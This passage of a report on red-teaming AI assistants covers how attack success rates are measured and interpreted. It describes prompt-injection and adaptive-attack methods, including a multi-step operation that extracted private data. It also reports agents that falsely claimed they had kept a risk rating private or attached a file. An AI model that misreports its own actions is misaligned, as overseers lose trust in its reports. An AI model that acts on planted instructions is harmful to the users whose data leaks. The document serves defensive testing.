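Testers can also use the logs to find runs in which the agent never reached the point of danger. If the search did not return the planted ticket, the run does not show that the model resists planted instructions. Baek and colleagues marked such checks as not applicable and reported how many there were. For one agent on the Korean institute's scenarios, 2.5 percent of checks were not applicable in the Singapore test software and 19.1 percent in the Korean. Without this percentage, readers could mistake an agent that often got stuck for a safe one.

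A red team needs logs of an agent's actions because the agent's own account of them can be false. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, then sent the customer the rating and reported that it had kept it private. Another agent told a new employee that a handbook was attached to an email, but the tool call contained no attachment.

Testing the model alone would miss most of the faults in the data map, because the model has no influence over the HR manager's credentials, an outdated permission in the index or a background service that opens web addresses. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product. Microsoft adds that testing the model alone will miss some agent failures, such as data that contaminates a session or one agent claiming permissions it does not have when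 it contacts another.

### Where published guidance differs

OWASP's guide is much broader than the procedure for the company assistant, since it also covers bias, toxic language and false answers. Its checklists help testers find kinds of attack they forgot, but the company still has to decide which users, documents and channels to combine. A newer OWASP manual comes closer to covering that decision. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, the manual has eight phases. One maps data flows and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and another examines whether an attack persists beyond a single session. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026.

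Bullwinkel and colleagues would probably object to a plan of only 1,440 fixed runs, because they distinguish red teaming from benchmarking and consider human judgement essential for finding new kinds of failure. In one of their operations, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Testers would not have found that sequence by working through a grid of sources and channels. But a grid is better for checking every pair of user and document, which a creative tester would find tedious and might not finish. The company needs both, and should set aside time for testers to investigate anything odd in the logs.

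The joint government tests were instead designed to improve methods for testing agents. Seah and colleagues brought together institutes from nine jurisdictions and tested two agents in English and eight other languages. They took most tasks from public benchmarks, and their tools only simulated real actions. Baek and colleagues used more realistic tools but included no attacker. They deliberately gave the agents unfiltered access to everything in the test environment, so their results depend heavily on the model's judgement about what to read and share. A company also has to test its permission checks.

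The government tests show how important ordinary tasks are. In one test, agents moved software settings from a private project to a public one. Two of the three models did everything the task required, but no model completed more than one run in ten without mishandling some data.

A company can borrow these scenarios, but the scores are harder to transfer. The Singapore and Korean institutes agreed on the tasks, models and criteria, then built their test software separately. On the Singapore scenarios, the best agent completed 58.3 percent of runs correctly and safely in one institute's software and 35.0 percent in the other's. Nearly all its runs were safe in both, so most of the gap came from how well it completed the tasks.

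OWASP advises retesting after each repair, and the newer manual recommends adding successful attacks to the automatic checks that run whenever developers change the software. For the company assistant, a new model, a new data source or a change to the permission system should also trigger another round of tests. Testers will need new attacks as well as old ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests must keep changing because attackers adapt to particular targets and defences.

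## How to measure and interpret red-team results

A system that resists almost every attack can still leak, because an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker has a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 1,000.

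| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If each attack email is a tenth as likely to succeed against a new model, the attacker needs about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. The improvement is still useful, because 1,000 strange emails are easier to notice than 100.

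### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose two assistants follow planted instructions in 0.5 percent of attempts on average. The first does so at the same rate in every task. The second follows half the instructions in one task out of 100 and none in the others. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a single task, picked at random, has a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once against the first assistant but only a 1 percent chance against the second. If the attacker picks a new task at random for each attempt, the chance is 39 percent against either.

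Real systems are often more like the second assistant. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from early 2025 on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent. If each attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so some attacks must have been much less likely to succeed than the average.

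The Arena results show a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios. If they had spread the attempts evenly, and each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, they would have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Uneven effort probably explains part of the difference, and the rest suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

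Attackers learn from earlier attempts, which can make later ones more likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks from one participant that used nearly the same template, so these attacks are closer to one discovery than to 63.

A model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, can change how much repeated attempts help an attacker. When Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied temperature in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts spread over a much wider range. Repetition helps most with prompts that work only some of the time, so two systems with the same average can differ greatly after 100 attempts. A red team should therefore measure success over repeated attempts directly.

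### What a clean result rules out

If no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. In Arceo and Narsing's experiment, for example, none of 90 injection probes got past the permission check. To find the highest rate that is compatible with such a result at 95 percent confidence, a tester solves:

(1 − p)^90 = 0.05

If 90 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A system with that rate would pass the test one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean attempts, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes almost 3,000. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a test with 520 attempts has a 59 percent chance of finding nothing.

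The 3.3 percent limit would matter if a model had refused the 90 probes, because a different wording might work on the next attempt. Wording cannot change the outcome of a permission check, so 90 blocked probes mainly confirm that the programmers connected the check properly. To find wrong labels or routes that skip the check, testers need to vary the users, documents and routes rather than the wording.

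Attempts that resemble each other also provide less evidence than the same number of different ones. Arceo and Narsing's probes fell into four categories. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the average number of attempts in a group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. With 22.5 probes per category and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.15. The 90 probes then count as about 29 independent probes, and the upper limit rises to roughly 10 percent. This correction is approximate. A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so the tester has to assume a value.

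A tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the one before, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. If that campaign fails, the true success rate for similar campaigns could still be as high as 95 percent by the same calculation. If three separate teams each run a campaign and none succeeds, the upper limit is still 63 percent.

A clean campaign is stronger evidence of safety if the testers usually break into vulnerable systems and usually fail against acceptably safe ones. Suppose a team breaks into 90 percent of vulnerable systems and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. A clean result then reduces the odds that a system is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks into 85 percent of the safe systems, a clean result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against vulnerable systems with a positive control, a system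 with a known weakness. For the company assistant, this could be a second test copy with the permission check switched off. If the testers cannot get salaries out of that copy either, their failure against the real configuration is little evidence that it is safe.

### Errors in scoring

A reported success can be a mistake. *Agentic Security* describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful request. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for the share of reported successes that are real:

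πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

In this formula, π is the share of attacks that truly succeed, η (eta) is the chance that the scorer recognises a real success, and φ (phi) is the chance that it reports a failed attack as a success. For simple scorers that look for certain phrases, the paper estimates η at 0.9 and φ at 0.3. If 1 percent of attacks succeed, only about 3 percent of the successes such a scorer reports are real.

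Missed leaks make a clean result less convincing. If the scorer recognises only half of all leaks, 90 attempts without a reported leak are consistent with a true leak rate as high as about 6.5 percent. People should check every reported leak and a sample of the attempts that appeared to fail.

### Failures of a kind not yet seen

A red team also has to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If six kinds have each appeared once in 240 sessions, that chance is about 2.5 percent.

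Teams often check their results during testing and stop when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary confidence limits too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit that stays valid however often the team checks its results. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was also tighter than a simple one based on the Good-Turing estimate.

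The basic version assumes that the sessions are independent and have the same mix of tasks as real use. It therefore suits employees' ordinary questions but would not cover an attacker who looks for the rarest failure.

### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Many evaluations reuse a fixed set of attacks. The results show how a system handles those attacks, but an adaptive attacker can write new ones.

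The agent in CAISI's early-2025 tests was much more resistant to existing attacks than the previous version of the same model. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on the set-aside tasks, so the improvement did not come only from tailoring attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments.

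*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on 12 published defences. These defences work by changing the prompt, training the model on known attacks, using a separate detector or relying on information hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method that seemed most promising, gave it a large computing budget and let it adapt based on earlier results. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed against more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks.

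| What the testers attacked | Existing attacks | New or adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Two defences that change the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Model trained with the SecAlign method | 2% | 96% |

The last column does not predict how often a customer could attack the company assistant successfully. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Their automated attacks on detectors had access to the detectors' confidence scores, but a customer who submits a ticket would normally see nothing. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

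Keeping a defence secret may not help much, however. One of the 12 defences failed against 76 percent of attacks designed without knowledge of it and 95 percent of those designed with full knowledge. Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. In a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

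All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate when the defence relies on prompts, training or detectors, but they are not evidence against permission checks or information-flow control.

Fixed attack sets are still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned. They also take little effort to run, and a high attack success rate is clear evidence of a problem. A low rate should lead to adaptive testing.

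### Finding the layer responsible

Logs show where a secret travelled, but they may not show which component could have stopped it. To find out, the team changes one component, keeps everything else the same and repeats the test. Suppose it tries two models in the company assistant, with and without a rule that blocks email to outside addresses, and gets these attack success rates:

| | Older model | Newer model |
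|---|---|---|
| Outside addresses allowed | 20% | 2% |
| Outside addresses blocked | 0% | 0% |

Changing the model lowers the rate by 18 percentage points if the assistant can send email outside the company, and by nothing if it can't. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one component depends on another, so no single percentage describes the model's share of the risk. If the company changes the model first and then adds the email rule, the model seems responsible for 18 points of the improvement and the rule for two. If it adds the rule first, the rule seems responsible for all 20.

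The same pattern can occur between two parts of the application. In Arceo and Narsing's experiment, moving the agent's loop to the server lowered the leak rate on injection probes from 80 to 62 percent without the permission check, but made no difference when the check was in place.

A result of zero can also hide a weak safeguard. With the older model, only the blocking rule prevents the leak. If an administrator later makes an exception for a supplier's address, anyone who can read that mailbox may be able to steal data. The team should test each safeguard with the others switched off, in a copy of the system that contains only invented data.

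Comparing the same cases before and after a change gives clearer results than comparing totals. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed before a change and 11 succeed after it. The totals alone are weak evidence of improvement. But if 8 attacks succeeded both times, 12 succeeded only before and 3 succeeded only after, a split this uneven would occur about 3.5 percent of the time if the change had no effect. This is McNemar's test, which *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents can do, specifies for comparing defences on identical cases. When several attacks share a task, *PACE* treats the task as the unit for estimating uncertainty.

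### Two audits of the research

Published results are harder to interpret because researchers study some questions much more than others. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the stage at which each attack or defence first acts.

| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Content enters the knowledge base | 42 | 4 |
| The system searches for passages | 5 | 12 |
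| Retrieved passages are in the context | 1 | 21 |
| An attacker tries to obtain private content | 16 | 19 |

The imbalance suggests that a company will find little tested guidance on deciding what to admit. A filter or a more cautious model can still stop planted text later, so the imbalance does not mean that most of the 42 poisoning attacks have no defence. The exact numbers depend partly on judgement, because a language model screened the papers and experts then chose 132 of the 552 eligible ones and added three more.

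Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 defence studies, of which 108 (92 percent) reported improved protection, nine reported mixed effects and one reported worse protection. However, only 11 studies let an attacker adapt over several questions. Another 51 allowed a single question, and 25 had no interactive questioning.

These figures do not show that the 108 defences fail, since many may work well against the attacks their designers had in mind. Researchers are also less likely to publish a defence that did not help. But adaptive testing matters for defences that try to control what an answer reveals. Adaptive attackers recovered protected content in 4 percent of the studies of access controls and about a third of the studies that measured copied text or leaked personal details, though there were only 14 of the latter.

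The results are also hard to apply to a company because only 16 of the 118 studies considered an authorised user as the attacker, and researchers used public question sets far more often than sensitive records. The review raised serious concerns about how 72 studies handled uncertainty, because they gave single figures without confidence limits, repeated runs or statistical tests.

### A minimum report

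A reader needs six things to interpret a red-team result: the attacker's goal, access and budget, the system's configuration, its usefulness, and the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues propose a similar list for research papers. For the company assistant, part of a report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a seeded secret from a salary file to an outside server |
| Access | Can submit tickets, emails and job applications, but sees no replies |
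| Budget | 12 combinations of source and output channel, 20 attempts each, with wordings revised after the first round |
| Configuration | Model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters, memory settings and test date |
| Result | 2 leaks in 240 completed runs, and 7 runs that crashed |
| Usefulness | 86 of 90 permitted questions answered correctly, with the median response time |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 to 3.0 percent at 95 percent confidence if the runs are independent, and wider if they are not |

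Each attack goal needs its own success rate. The 57 percent average in CAISI's tests covered both sending a harmless email and stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the email.

A red-team report should give exact counts and say what they count. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one response that the evaluators judged harmful. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of the responses were harmful.

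Crashed runs also need a separate count. *PACE* removes a result from its main table when more than 5 percent of the runs have technical failures.

Two reports that include all these details may still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that measures survival after three years in one group and after two years in the other. Comparing a single-attempt rate with the best of 100 attempts is a similar mistake, as is comparing rates from judges that define success differently.

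### When to test again

A result applies to the configuration that the team tested. Different changes affect different parts of it:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, system prompt or injection filter | Planted instructions, messages to people with fewer permissions, and ordinary tasks |
| Data source, index, login system or access rules | Plain questions from every identity, revoked access and deleted files |
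| Tool, file format or other output feature | Seeded secrets in every output channel |
| Memory or agent software | Tests over several sessions, and planted instructions from every source |

Replacing the model can change any measured rate that depended on the model refusing, but it does not invalidate a proof that forbidden passages stay out of the context. After a repair, the team should rerun the attack that exposed the fault. The number of runs depends on how often the attack worked before. If it succeeded half the time, five failed attempts in a row would be unlikely unless the repair had helped. If it succeeded 5 percent of the time, the team would need 59 failed attempts in a row for similar evidence.

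The team should also run a small set of tests on a schedule, because some changes happen without the company doing anything. A vendor may update a hosted model or add a feature to an office assistant, and attackers may develop new methods.
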